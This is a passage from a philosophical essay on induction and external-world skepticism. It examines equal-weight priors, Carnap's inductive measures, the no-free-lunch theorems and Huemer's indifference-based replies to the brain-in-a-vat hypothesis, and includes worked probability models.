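|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose that the first two individuals are F. Two state descriptions remain, one in which the third is also F, with a weight of 1/4, and one in which it is not, with a weight of 1/12. The first weighs three times as much as the second, so the probability that the third individual is F is 3/4. Carnap's general formula gives the same result. If s₁ of the s individuals observed so far are F, the probability that the next one is F is

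$$\frac{s_1 + w}{s + k}$$

Here k is the number of kinds of individual that the language can distinguish, and w is the number of those kinds that are F. With a single property, k is 2 and w is 1, so after two Fs out of two, the probability that the next individual is F is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, which agrees with Laplace's rule of succession. For the ravens, the probability that the next one is black rises to 101/102, or about 99%. The probability that all 1,000 are black is 101/1,001, or about 10%.

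Learning is possible on this measure because it favors uniform worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, a uniform structure covers few state descriptions, so each of them gets a large share of the structure's probability. With four individuals, the structure with four Fs covers one state description and the structure with two Fs covers six.

However, Carnap could not defend this measure by appealing to indifference. He admitted that structure descriptions differ conspicuously in their logical features, and said that only the measure's consequences could justify it. The measure also depends on vocabulary. If we add an unrelated property G to the language, there are four kinds of individual, two of which are F. The probability of a third F after two then falls from 3/4 to (2 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 2/3, although we have learned nothing new about F.

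Carnap later replaced this single measure with a family of measures that differ in how quickly observed frequencies outweigh the prior. Equal weight on state descriptions is the limiting case, in which observed frequencies never outweigh the prior.

### The random-worlds method

Equal weights are more useful when the evidence already includes statistics about a whole population. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) developed them into a technique for artificial intelligence called the random-worlds method. Everything the reasoner knows goes into a knowledge base, and every world with N individuals in which the knowledge base is true gets equal weight. The reasoner's degree of belief in a claim is the fraction of those worlds in which the claim is true. Since the true number of individuals is usually large but unknown, the method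 uses the value this fraction approaches as N grows.

Suppose a doctor knows only that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and that Eric has jaundice. In every world consistent with this knowledge, about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. Since nothing the doctor knows distinguishes Eric from the other patients with jaundice, he has hepatitis in about 80% of these worlds. Equal weights therefore give the doctor a degree of belief of 0.8, which seems right. The method also handles many other problems well. For example, it gives specific information priority over general information.

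The method fails when the statistic comes from a sample. If 90% of the birds in a sample can fly, we would like our degree of belief that a bird outside the sample can fly to be about 0.9. The method gives 1/2, because it treats the birds in the sample and all other birds as two unrelated populations. This is the same result as in the ravens example. The doctor's 80% figure covers every patient with jaundice, but in practice people arrive at such figures by generalizing from samples, which equal weights do not support.

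Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest several remedies. One is to represent the individuals better, e.g. in a way that reflects the genes shared by animals of the same kind. Another is to add a statement to the knowledge base that the sample is probably representative, but this assumes the confidence that a theory of learning should explain. A third is their random-propensities method, which gives equal weight to each possible tendency of birds to fly. This method learns from samples, but by their own account it learns "too often." Given only that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall.

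### The no-free-lunch theorem

The proof above applies to someone who updates from an equal-weight prior. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, apply to every method of prediction, including those that don't use probabilities. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, summarizes them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems. The theorems measure performance only on cases that were not in the data, since any method can reproduce the cases that were.

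*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald 2021) illustrates the idea with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. A prediction rule specifies a guess for each of seven situations: the first morning, the two possible histories after one day, and the four possible histories after two days. So there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. If the eight histories have equal weight, each rule therefore has an expected error rate of 1/2.

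*The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) gives a simple proof. Once you fix a rule, its hits and misses determine the history, because a hit means that the predicted outcome occurred and a miss means that the other one did. Each possible record of hits and misses therefore matches exactly one history, whichever rule you chose. The article uses this result against Roger White, who argued in 2015 that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly, which would have let a defender of induction accept equal weights. But in the strictly alternating sequence ABABAB..., a rule that predicts whichever outcome has been less common (or A in a tie) is always right, and a rule that predicts the more common outcome (or B in a tie) is always wrong.

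The theorem also covers methods for choosing among methods. Scientists often choose by cross-validation, which means testing several methods on data they held back and then using the one that did best. Wolpert imagines a scientist who instead always uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does just as well on new cases.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that, under equal weights, past success can't tell us which kinds of prediction to trust either, because finding that out is also a learning problem and the same count applies to it. They make a similar point about evolution with an imaginary population in which each creature follows an inborn rule. Every day the creatures face a question, and those that answer wrongly die. If the initial population contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on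 the fourth. Natural selection can favor creatures that reason inductively only if the initial mix of rules already makes past success relevant to future success.

### The dispute over the theorem

Critics such as the philosopher Gerhard Schurz object that the no-free-lunch theorem rests on an equal-weight prior. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) answers that he uses uniform averages only as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the equal-weight prior is correct. He adds that the theorem still holds if we average over all possible priors, most of which are not uniform.

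Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that averaging evenly over all priors just applies the equal-weight prior at a higher level. Wolpert's own proof supports this, because it includes the step that, by symmetry, the average of all the distributions gives every possible problem the same probability. The extended theorem is therefore not a separate reason to think that no method is better than another.

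Wolpert also appeals to physics, where statistical mechanics successfully treats every detailed arrangement of a system's parts with a given total energy as equally likely. Schurz replies that this success concerns how certain physical systems behave, not what someone should believe before having any such evidence.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He asks users of a learning method to show that the true distribution suits it, but he has not justified the uniform distribution himself. Without that assumption, we can still prove a weaker theorem, that every rule for making predictions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. This means that no such rule works everywhere, but not that all of them are equally good.

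### Refuting equal weights or supporting the skeptic

Carnap and Schwarz assume that past experience should influence our expectations, and conclude from this proof that equal weights are mistaken. The skeptic assumes equal weights and concludes from the same proof that past experience should not influence our expectations. Both inferences are valid. Most people are much more confident that seeing a hundred black ravens is evidence about the next one than they are of any principle about possible worlds, and this gives them a good reason to side with Carnap. But it will not persuade a skeptic, who doubts that past ravens are evidence about the next one.

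To persuade the skeptic, opponents of equal weights need an objection other than that equal weights prevent learning. They also have to say which unequal weights should replace them. If we move some weight from AAA to AAB in the universe with eight worlds, for example, two As become evidence that the next outcome will be B. As Wolpert emphasizes, showing that the right distribution is not uniform does not tell us which method to use.

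The skeptic has to explain why sequences, rather than proportions, should get equal weight. Huemer concedes that weighting sequences equally is a natural choice, and Smithson's symmetry constraint supports it, because sequences are equally specific while different proportions cover different numbers of sequences. But Norton's example of the collector's coins suggests that the finest division of possibilities is not always the right one.

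The skeptic also has to accept the confident opinions that come with the prior, such as that about half of the unseen ravens are white. Schurz makes a similar complaint about infinite sequences of outcomes. For these, the counterpart of equal weights gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer program could generate and in which the frequency of A tends to 1/2. People who adopt it are certain in advance that the world is irregular, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have no reason to favor any world over another.

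Finally, the skeptic has to insist that the weights are exactly equal. Suppose you are almost sure that equal weight on state descriptions is the right prior, but give Carnap's measure odds of one in a billion. A hundred black ravens in a row have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ on equal weights and 1/101 on Carnap's measure, so seeing them favors his measure by a factor of more than 10²⁸. You would then be about 99% confident that the next raven is black. You could avoid this by giving the same odds to a mirror image of Carnap's measure, which swaps black and white for every raven after the hundredth. The two would cancel out, returning the probability that the next raven is black to 1/2. So the skeptic has to claim that every prior that lets us learn has an opposite that deserves exactly as much weight.

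## Checking what equal weights imply about the external world

In the universes where a process produces A or B, the observer could see each outcome, but if the external-world skeptic is right, we observe only how things seem to us. To find out what equal weights imply about the external world, we therefore need possible worlds that specify our experience and the facts outside us separately.

### The argument from equal credence

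The skeptical argument that Schwarz rejects in *Indifference* starts from all the possible individuals who have the experiences and apparent memories that you have now. Some of them live where you think you live, in a world exactly as you take the actual world to be. Others are brains in vats, or live in worlds where induction fails. The argument then runs:

1. You should give equal credence (degree of belief) to every possibility compatible with your experience.
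2. Many or most of these possibilities are skeptical.
3. Therefore, your ordinary beliefs about the external world are improbable.

An equal-weight prior implies the equal-credence rule, because updating keeps the weights of the remaining worlds equal. Schwarz sets aside the difficulties that infinitely many possibilities create, and we can do the same by using a finite model.

### Ten experiences and ten outside facts

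Suppose your whole experience consists of the answers to ten yes/no questions, such as whether you seem to see a table and whether you seem to hear rain. The rest of the world consists of ten matching facts, such as whether there is a table and whether it is raining. You ordinarily believe that these facts are as they seem. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible worlds, one for each combination of the twenty answers, and each has the same prior probability.

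Your experience settles ten of the twenty answers. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, one for each combination of outside facts. All ten outside facts match your experience in exactly one of these worlds, so the probability that your senses are completely accurate is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. The probability was the same before you had any experience.

Individual beliefs do no better. There is a table in 512 of the 1,024 remaining worlds, so the probability that there is a table is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if you had seemed to see an empty room. Your experience carries no information about what lies outside it. With n experiences and n outside facts, the probability that everything matches is

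$$P(\text{all } n \text{ match} \mid \text{experience}) = \frac{1}{2^n}$$

so the more you experience, the less likely it is that your experience has been accurate throughout.

In this model, a skeptical world is one where the outside facts differ from how they seem, for whatever reason. The model includes no vats or demons to explain the difference. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz describes an extreme case in which he seems to be typing on a laptop in a café but is really living the life of Napoleon and directing troops on a battlefield.

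In the model, equal weights also include an assumption about perception. They make every course of experience equally probable whatever the outside facts are, as if coin tosses determined what you see. Anyone who starts with this prior is 99.9% sure, before having any experience, that their senses will get something wrong.

### How many of the possibilities are skeptical?

Strictly, a world is skeptical only if most of your beliefs about it are false. Most are false in 386 of the 1,024 worlds (38%), most are true in another 386, and exactly half are true in the other 252. So most worlds in this model are not skeptical.

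This is because each question has only two answers, so a random answer is right half the time. If each question instead has four answers, e.g. that the table is round, square, oval or absent, then each belief has a probability of 1/4, and most of your beliefs are false in about 92% of the worlds that fit your experience. Real questions usually have far more than four answers, so the premise is plausible wherever we can count the possibilities.

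The tiny probability that all of your beliefs are true does not by itself make any of them unjustified. If you had ten independent beliefs and were 95% sure of each, you could be justified in holding each one, even though the probability that all ten were true would be only about 60%. The skeptical problem comes from the probabilities of individual beliefs. In the yes/no version, the probability that there is a table is 1/2, which does not make it unlikely, so the conclusion that ordinary beliefs are improbable overstates what follows. But a probability of 1/2 does not justify believing that there is a table, and the ambitious skeptic needs no more than that.

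Some philosophers would dispute which possibilities count as skeptical. David Chalmers argues that if we live in a computer simulation, there are still trees, because trees exist as long as something plays the right structural and causal role. Schwarz is not convinced, but he does not rule it out. If Chalmers is right, many simulated worlds belong with the ordinary ones. His argument does not apply to worlds where nothing plays the role of the trees. In Berry's example from *External World Skepticism, Confidence and Psychologism about the Problem of Priors*, everything more than a certain distance from you is pea soup, which forms itself into houses, trees and mountains as you approach.

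One could also object to the phrase "compatible with your experience." If your evidence includes the facts you perceive, and you perceive all ten outside facts, then only one world remains and your beliefs are certain to be true. Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, calls this strategy implausible and poorly motivated. Even if it works, it covers only what you perceive. Berry points out that even if we count "there is a tower over there" as something you learn by looking, you have only looked so far, and everything past that distance might be pea soup. In the model, if you perceive three of the ten outside facts, 128 worlds remain, and each of the other seven facts still has a probability of 1/2.

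### Objections to the rule of equal credence

Schwarz's objection that the rule leads to skepticism will not persuade a skeptic. The philosopher Adam Elga defends equal credence only for possibilities within a single world. He considers it absurd to extend the rule to different worlds because, as *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) explains, they can differ greatly in plausibility. But the skeptic will ask what makes one world more plausible than another before any experience.

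Schwarz also raises an objection that does not assume skepticism is false. Suppose you know that a random process will run ten times, with a 90% chance of producing A each time. If you go by the chances, the probability of ten As is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But your evidence is compatible with all 1,024 sequences of outcomes, and giving them equal credence makes the probability of ten As about 0.1%. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, argues that going by the chances conflicts with equal credence for anyone who thinks that the actual frequency of an outcome can differ from its chance.

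This conflict remains even though nobody knows any chances before having experiences, because a prior that precedes all experience still has to include a probability for ten As on the supposition that the chance of A is 90%. Equal weights make that probability 1/1,024. The skeptic could instead hold that chances consist only in what actually happens, but that is a substantial claim about the world and a strange one for a skeptic to depend on.

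### Huemer on the broad vat hypothesis

In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer argues that the principle of indifference counts against the skeptic. If the vat hypothesis doesn't specify what the brain experiences, it makes experience like yours extremely unlikely, and if it does, it has an extremely low prior probability.

On the broad vat hypothesis, the scientists' computer could produce any sequence of experiences. Huemer begins by treating all these sequences as equally probable. To show what a typical one would be like, he had a computer generate 200 images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, choosing each pixel's color at random from 16.7 million. To a human viewer they all looked like the same static, and a slide show of them had no detectable pattern. Huemer says you could watch for the rest of your life and never see an image that looked like anything but noise. If all sequences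 were equally probable, a brain in a vat would have practically no chance of coherent experience, so the coherence of your experience would be very strong evidence against the broad vat hypothesis.

The skeptic can object that scientists would not choose experiences at random. If they want the brain to have coherent experiences, it will have them, however rare such sequences are among all the possible ones. Huemer agrees that it is better to apply indifference to the characteristics of the scientists and their equipment, because these explain the experiences. But he thinks the result is much the same, because only a narrow range of these characteristics would give the brain a life like yours:

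- **Goals.** The scientists might want to give the brain pleasure or the sensation of purple, or to make a simulation that is funny, beautiful or morally improving. Few possible goals would lead them to simulate an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century.
- **Equipment.** The computer would have to run without noticeable failures or delays, and it would need to have every part of the virtual world ready before the brain explored it.
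- **Skill.** The scientists would have to write a program of perhaps billions of lines in which you never notice a bug.

Huemer does not estimate what proportion of the possibilities meet these conditions. This makes the argument from goals and equipment less secure than the argument from pixels, because we can count images but have no list of possible goals. His sense of which goals would be reasonable also comes from knowing people, and someone who doubts the external world may doubt that knowledge too. Schwarz asks what entitles us to any view, before experience, about the aims of those who run a simulation. There might not be anyone running it, if the computers formed through random fluctuations of matter. He still thinks most programs would produce poorer and more chaotic experiences than his, but he concludes only that his evidence is "somewhat" more likely outside a simulation.

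Huemer compares the demon and dream hypotheses to a theory about the planets. In 1787, Newton's theory of gravity explains why the planets follow Kepler's laws, but a philosopher suggests that God may be pushing them along those paths instead. God could have moved them in any other way, or could have followed Kepler's laws until January 1, 1787 and then stopped, so the probability of the observed motions on this theory is close to zero. Huemer thinks that the demon and dream hypotheses have the same defect, since they could accommodate any experience. He allows that someone might invent a mechanism that could only produce experiences more or less like ours. He would then take it seriously, but as a new scientific theory, as people came to do with Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves.

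### The ordinary world could also have been different

The skeptic can try the same argument against the ordinary-world hypothesis. If you know only that you reliably perceive some external world, you might have been an octopus, or lived on Mars or in the 26th century, so your exact experience is very unlikely on this broad hypothesis too. Huemer agrees, but his evidence is only some general features of your experience, namely that you seem to perceive lasting physical objects and never notice anything like a program bug or a delay. He argues that the ordinary-world hypothesis explains these features and the broad vat hypothesis does not.

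A skeptic might answer that the ordinary-world hypothesis does not explain coherent experiences either. The physical world could have been chaotic, with its properties randomly distributed and constantly changing, and then even perfectly accurate perception would look like static. Huemer accepts this, so he adds to the hypothesis the claim that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. He considers this fair because the vat hypothesis already includes lasting objects, such as the brain, the vat and the computer. If both hypotheses include such objects, only the ordinary-world hypothesis makes coherent experience likely, because the experiences of a brain in a vat do not correspond to the objects around it.

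### The narrow hypothesis and the simulation of the real world

The skeptic can avoid the problem of unlikely experience by adding to the vat hypothesis. One could add that the brain has coherent experiences, or describe its experiences exactly, or specify that the scientists have perfect equipment and want to simulate an ordinary life. Huemer replies that this only moves the improbability from the likelihood to the prior. The narrow hypothesis is the broad one together with an addition, so by the rules of probability

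$$P(\text{narrow}) = P(\text{broad}) \times P(\text{coherent experience} \mid \text{broad})$$

If coherent experience has a probability of one in a million on the broad hypothesis, then the narrow hypothesis has one-millionth the prior probability of the broad one.

The economist Bryan Caplan questions this in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club, Part 2*, part of an online discussion of a textbook by Huemer. Caplan suggests comparing the real world with a "Simulation-of-the-Real-World" theory, on which we are in a simulation inspired by a real world. He admits that this may sound contrived but notes that engineers are already trying to simulate reality. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, gives the same answer as before, that the extra assumption raises the likelihood but lowers the prior by at least the same ratio. He thinks that "they simulate the real world" is much more specific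 than it sounds, since it includes a simulation without detectable flaws and scientists who choose to simulate a society far less advanced than their own.

Caplan, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, grants that the assumption makes the prior lower, but asks why it should make it low, since in fiction simulating reality is the main thing people do with a brain in a vat. He thinks everything depends on the real world having a high prior compared with all the alternatives. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, replies to the point about fiction that writers choose perfect simulations because they make good stories. This seems right, and Caplan's appeal to engineers and films also has the problem that we know about them only through our experience of the external world.

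But Caplan's question still matters, because the conclusion depends on the size of the number that Huemer does not estimate. Call it f, the probability of experience like yours on the broad vat hypothesis. If the two broad hypotheses have equal priors and the ordinary one makes such experience nearly certain, the probability that you are in a vat is

$$\frac{f}{1+f}$$

If a third of possible vat scientists would simulate an ordinary life, the probability that we are brains in vats is 25%. If one in a thousand would, it is about 0.1%, and if one in a billion would, it is about one in a billion.

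Even if the vat hypothesis has only a tiny probability, that does not settle every form of the dispute. A single ticket in a large lottery is almost certain to lose, but some philosophers deny that its holder is justified in believing that it will. Huemer suggests that lotteries are special because you know that the same grounds for "this ticket will lose" also support a false belief about the winning ticket. He sees no reason to think that our grounds for rejecting the vat hypothesis similarly support a falsehood. Berry distinguishes skepticism about belief from skepticism about confidence, which makes the lottery less important. The ticket holder may be wrong to believe that the ticket will lose but is certainly right to be confident that it will, and Berry thinks vats disturb people because they suggest that we should not even be confident of having hands.

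### The model with Huemer's weights

We can add Huemer's reasoning to the twenty-fact model. We call any 32 of the 1,024 possible answer sequences orderly. We give half of the prior to the ordinary-world hypothesis, on which the outside facts form one of the 32 orderly sequences and your experience copies them, so each of these 32 worlds gets 1/64. We spread the other half evenly over all 1,048,576 worlds. This even spread represents the broad vat hypothesis, on which experience has no connection to the outside facts.

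Suppose you now have a particular orderly experience. On the ordinary-world hypothesis, its probability was 1/32, and on the broad vat hypothesis it was 1/1,024. The priors are equal, so the posterior probability of the ordinary-world hypothesis is

$$\frac{1/32}{1/32 + 1/1{,}024} = \frac{32}{33} \approx 97\%$$

Disorderly experience would have refuted the ordinary-world hypothesis, and 992 of the 1,024 possible sequences are disorderly. The result is still 32/33 if we also give the vat worlds orderly outside facts, the kind of matching Huemer recommends. Experiences in these worlds still range freely over all 1,024 sequences, so yours is still 32 times as likely on the ordinary-world hypothesis.

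The priors also need not be equal. If you have thirty experiences instead of ten and there are still only 32 orderly sequences, an orderly sequence favors the ordinary world by a factor of 2³⁰/32, or more than 33 million. The ordinary-world hypothesis would then be far more probable than the broad vat hypothesis even if its prior were one in a thousand.

Your experience cannot favor the ordinary-world hypothesis over the narrow vat hypothesis, on which your experience is orderly and the outside facts are unrelated to it. Suppose we give each hypothesis half of the prior. Each makes your particular experience 1/32 probable, so each still has probability 1/2 afterward, whether you have thirty experiences or thirty thousand. Huemer would say that the narrow vat hypothesis should get only 1/32 of the broad one's prior, because only one in 32 of the possible experiences is orderly. That gives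 it 1/2 × 1/32 = 1/64, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of the ordinary world, as before.

The result also depends on including order in the ordinary-world hypothesis. Suppose instead that the outside facts could form any of the 1,024 sequences and that your experience copies them. Every experience then has the same probability, 1/1,024, on the ordinary hypothesis and on the vat hypothesis. If the probability that your experience copies the outside facts starts at 1/2, it stays at 1/2, and if it starts at 99%, it stays at 99%. Huemer defends direct realism, the view that perception makes us directly aware of the external world, and he compares this to giving a high prior to the claim that things are generally as they appear. That may well be reasonable, but in this model our confidence in that claim comes entirely from the prior.

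With equal weights on all worlds, Huemer is still right that orderly experience favors the ordinary world, but the ordinary world's prior is too low for this to make it probable. The 32 ordinary worlds have a combined prior of 1/32,768, and an orderly experience makes them 32 times more probable, which is still only 1/1,024. For each of them, there are 1,023 worlds with orderly but inaccurate experience. Huemer's reply therefore works only if hypotheses, and not complete worlds, get roughly equal weight, so that the 32 ordinary worlds together have a prior comparable to that of a million vat worlds.

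### Is indifference between hypotheses defensible?

Huemer's reason for this is that hypotheses about the source of experience are more basic than the experiences, since the source explains them. He admits he has very little idea what the prior of the ordinary-world hypothesis is. He claims only that there is no reason to give the broad vat hypothesis a vastly higher one, since the two are about equally simple and general, and the ordinary one is, if anything, more intuitive. He thinks it is up to skeptics to produce any other way of applying indifference that they think gives a better result for the vat.

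Smithson argues that the principle of indifference, if it supports anything here, supports the inductive skeptic. His symmetry constraint forbids an even split between the three of clubs and all the other cards. It also seems to forbid an even split between a hypothesis true in 32 worlds and one true in a million, as equal weights on complete worlds would. Huemer can answer that "perception" and "a vat" are equally specific as mechanisms, and that the number of worlds in which each operates is irrelevant.

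We also have to decide how many skeptical mechanisms there are. A dream, a demon and a simulation would each seem to deserve as much weight as a vat. In the model, if there are 32 skeptical mechanisms and each gets the same prior as the ordinary one, an orderly experience raises the probability of the ordinary world only to 1/2. Huemer could reply that our real evidence is far stronger than 32 to 1, so it would take an enormous number of rivals to outweigh it. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, shows that such rivals are easy to generate. The scientist who keeps your brain in a vat might also be a brain in a vat, whose keeper lives in a demon's illusion, and so on without limit. Infinitely many hypotheses can't all have equal priors, so Bradley considers priors that decline as the layers increase. With these priors, the ordinary world is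 more probable than any single layered rival, but less probable than all the simulated possibilities together. Bradley compares only hypotheses that already entail your evidence and sets aside Huemer's argument from likelihoods, though he allows that the two approaches might be stronger in combination.

Indifference between hypotheses also needs limits. Schwarz objects that if every theory compatible with the evidence gets equal credence, the theory of evolution is no more credible than creationism or Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world began five minutes ago. Huemer can treat Russell's suggestion as he treats the narrow vat hypothesis. A world that began five minutes ago could have begun with any memories and any fossils, so the hypothesis that it began with the ones we have has a much lower prior probability.

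However, the skeptic can use the same reasoning against the ordinary world. The broad hypothesis is that there is an orderly external world and that you have experiences of some kind. The ordinary-world hypothesis adds that the experiences are accurate. The model has 1,024 possible patterns of error, from no mistakes to ten, and only one is free of mistakes. If all the patterns get equal weight, the ordinary-world hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of the broad hypothesis's probability, and an orderly experience raises that share to 1/32. So besides assuming that the external world is orderly, Huemer has to treat "experience copies the world" as a basic alternative while treating "the scientists copy the world" as a detail.

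This difference has some support. If tables and rain cause your experiences of them, a single kind of process explains why all ten experiences are accurate, whereas a typical pattern of error needs a further explanation of why three particular experiences are right and the other seven wrong. Deliberate deception by scientists who want you to have a convincing ordinary life would also be a single process, but it involves scientists and their purposes in addition to everything needed to produce your experiences. These reasons concern explanation and simplicity, though, and don't follow from indifference alone.

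The skeptic might reply that it is dogmatic to be confident of anything contingent before having any experience. Berry shows that this standard is impossible to meet. Twenty independent facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, and the probabilities of these combinations must add up to 1. At least one combination therefore has a probability of no more than 1/2²⁰, and anyone with a coherent prior must be at least 99.9999% sure that it is false. Equal weights make you this confident that any given combination is false. The skeptic therefore needs a reason to object specifically to confidence in the ordinary world, and the usual reason is that favoring that world seems arbitrary.

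Doubts about probability itself do little to help a skeptic who claims that our beliefs are unjustified. Huemer points out that if we cannot assess the probability that you have hands, we cannot say that it is low. He thinks this supports only a more modest skepticism, on which we do not know whether our beliefs about the external world are justified.

Other philosophers give hypotheses very unequal credence. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) gives all radically skeptical scenarios a combined credence of about 1%, but sees no good reason to give even 0.0001% to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night. He takes dreaming more seriously because people dream often and some researchers think dreams can be just like waking life, whereas there is no evidence for the aliens. This is a sensible way to compare skeptical scenarios, but it relies on evidence about sleep and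 science that the external-world skeptic will not grant. Schwarz holds that rationality requires giving negligible credence, prior to any evidence, to scenarios in which our experiences deceive us, and he does not try to derive the ordinary world's advantage from indifference. He admits that this requirement begs the question, and thinks we should not try to engage with skeptics on their own terms.

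## Spreading probability over laws and chances instead of worlds

Huemer spreads prior probability over hypotheses about the source of experience rather than over complete worlds, because the source explains the experiences. He had already developed this idea for prediction in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. If it works there, skeptics who give equal probability to every sequence of outcomes have applied the principle of indifference to the wrong alternatives.

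### Equal weight at the most basic level

One fact has explanatory priority over another if it is the right kind of fact to help explain the other. Huemer holds that causes are prior to their effects, earlier events to later ones, the parts of a thing to the whole, and the physical states of a brain to the mental states that depend on them. In his view, we should apply indifference to the alternatives at the most explanatorily basic level.

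Suppose someone has drawn a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles. If it was red, they made sure a lamp was on, and if it was blue or green, they made sure the lamp was off. You know nothing else. If you start from the lamp and give on and off a probability of 1/2 each, the marble was red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4, and green with probability 1/4. If you start from the marble, each color gets 1/3, so the lamp is on with probability 1/3. Most people would say 1/3. Huemer's rule gives the same answer, because the draw determined the state of the lamp and the lamp had no effect on the draw.

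In another case, scientists have put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, 100,000 of which are painful. The physical states are more basic than the experiences, so the rule makes the probability of pain 100,000/4,000,000, or 2.5%, rather than the 1/3 we would get by dividing the possibilities into pain, pleasure and neither. For Sue's 100-mile drive, the rule spreads probability evenly over her possible speeds, because her speed caused the trip to take as long as it did, so the answer is 2/3 rather than 1/2. Smithson does not see how the rule would apply to the cube factory, where no quantity causes the others.

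We often don't know what explains what. In another of Huemer's cases, psychologists find that a certain emotional attitude tends to go with a certain political belief, but they don't know whether the emotion causes the belief, the belief causes the emotion, or the two go together by coincidence. Huemer gives each of these theories a probability of 1/3 and then applies indifference within each one. This step matters for a prior that precedes all experience, because nobody could use the rule to set such a prior if they first had to discover causes by observation.

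### Deriving the rule of succession

The process that produces A or B each time it occurs may have an objective chance of producing A, i.e. a probability that belongs to the process itself, as a bias belongs to a coin. This chance helps to explain the outcomes and is not explained by them. Huemer therefore spreads probability evenly over every possible chance from 0 to 1. Smithson points out that Huemer could not have defended an even spread over proportions of As in the same way, because a proportion depends on the individual outcomes.

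If the chance of A is c, the probability that the first i outcomes are all A is cⁱ. You don't know c, so you average cⁱ over all its possible values:

$$P(\text{first } i \text{ outcomes all A}) = \int_0^1 c^{\,i}\,dc = \frac{1}{i+1}$$

This makes the probability of AA 1/3 and that of AAA 1/4, compared with 1/4 and 1/8 on the skeptic's prior. To find the probability of another A after i of them, divide the probability of i + 1 As in a row by the probability of i As in a row:

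$$P(\text{A next} \mid \text{first } i \text{ outcomes all A}) = \frac{1/(i+2)}{1/(i+1)} = \frac{i+1}{i+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 98 As, the next outcome is A with probability 99/100. Learning is possible because each A makes high chances of A more probable and low chances less probable. After ten As, you should be more than 99.9% sure that the chance of A is above 1/2. Carnap's measure on structure descriptions gives the same probabilities, but Huemer's reason for them does not depend on their consequences.

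The even spread gives an exceptionless law a prior probability of zero, because a chance of exactly 1 is a single point among infinitely many. No number of As can raise that probability. Huemer rejects this result, arguing that a law requiring A differs from a law giving A a chance of 1, because events with probability zero can happen. (If an infinitely sharp dart lands at random on a board, it hits a point that it had zero probability of hitting.) He considers giving a probability of 1/4 to the hypothesis that A is necessary, 1/4 to the hypothesis that it is impossible, and 1/2 to the even spread over chances. Then 97 As in a row make it 98% probable that A is necessary. But a single A also makes the next one 83% probable, which Huemer finds hard to believe. He suggests lowering this figure by adding other hypotheses, such as that no law governs the process.

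### If the chance might not be stable

The derivation assumes that the chance of A is the same every time, and a skeptic has no reason to grant this. Huemer answers with a more general argument, which Smithson sets out in detail. Let s be the prior probability that the chance is stable. If it is not stable, make the most pessimistic assumption, that past outcomes are irrelevant to future ones and each outcome is like the toss of a fair coin. Then

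$$P(\text{A next} \mid \text{first } i \text{ outcomes all A}) = \frac{\dfrac{s}{i+2} + \dfrac{1-s}{2^{\,i+1}}}{\dfrac{s}{i+1} + \dfrac{1-s}{2^{\,i}}}$$

If s, the prior probability of a stable chance, is 0.01, the probability that the next outcome is A is about 0.70 after ten As and 0.95 after twenty. Ten As in a row have a probability of 1/11 if the chance is stable and 1/1,024 if the process is a fair coin. They are therefore 93 times as likely under a stable chance, which raises the probability of a stable chance from 1% to 48%. After twenty As, it is 99.8%. Even if s were one in a million, thirty As would make another A about 96% probable.

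### A law that switches now

Smithson objects that no careful skeptic would choose the fair coin as the alternative, because it makes the run of As extremely improbable. Skeptics accept that the past has been regular, and doubt only that the future will be. They should therefore propose a rival law on which the chance of A is stable until now and then drops to zero. A long run of As is exactly as probable on this law as on a stable one, so the evidence cannot favor either. If the rival has prior probability t, the probability of another A approaches

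$$\frac{s}{s+t}$$

as the run gets longer. If s and t are equal, this is 1/2. Explanatory priority doesn't help here, because both hypotheses are about laws.

Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, makes a similar objection to David Armstrong. Armstrong held that if every F we have observed was G, the best explanation is a law of nature connecting being F to being G, which guarantees that future Fs will also be G. Beebee replies that "F and G have been necessarily connected so far" explains the observations just as well. Even if a law would best explain why past and future Fs are all G, it need not be the best explanation of the past cases alone.

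The weak point of the switching law is the time at which it switches. We are supposed to assign priors before any experience, when nothing singles out the moment when someone will later stop and calculate. If a law that switches after the hundredth outcome deserves the same prior as a stable law, so does one that switches after the ninety-ninth or the five-hundredth. These laws exclude one another, so their priors cannot add up to more than 1. If the stable law has a prior of 0.01, at most 99 switching laws can have the same prior.

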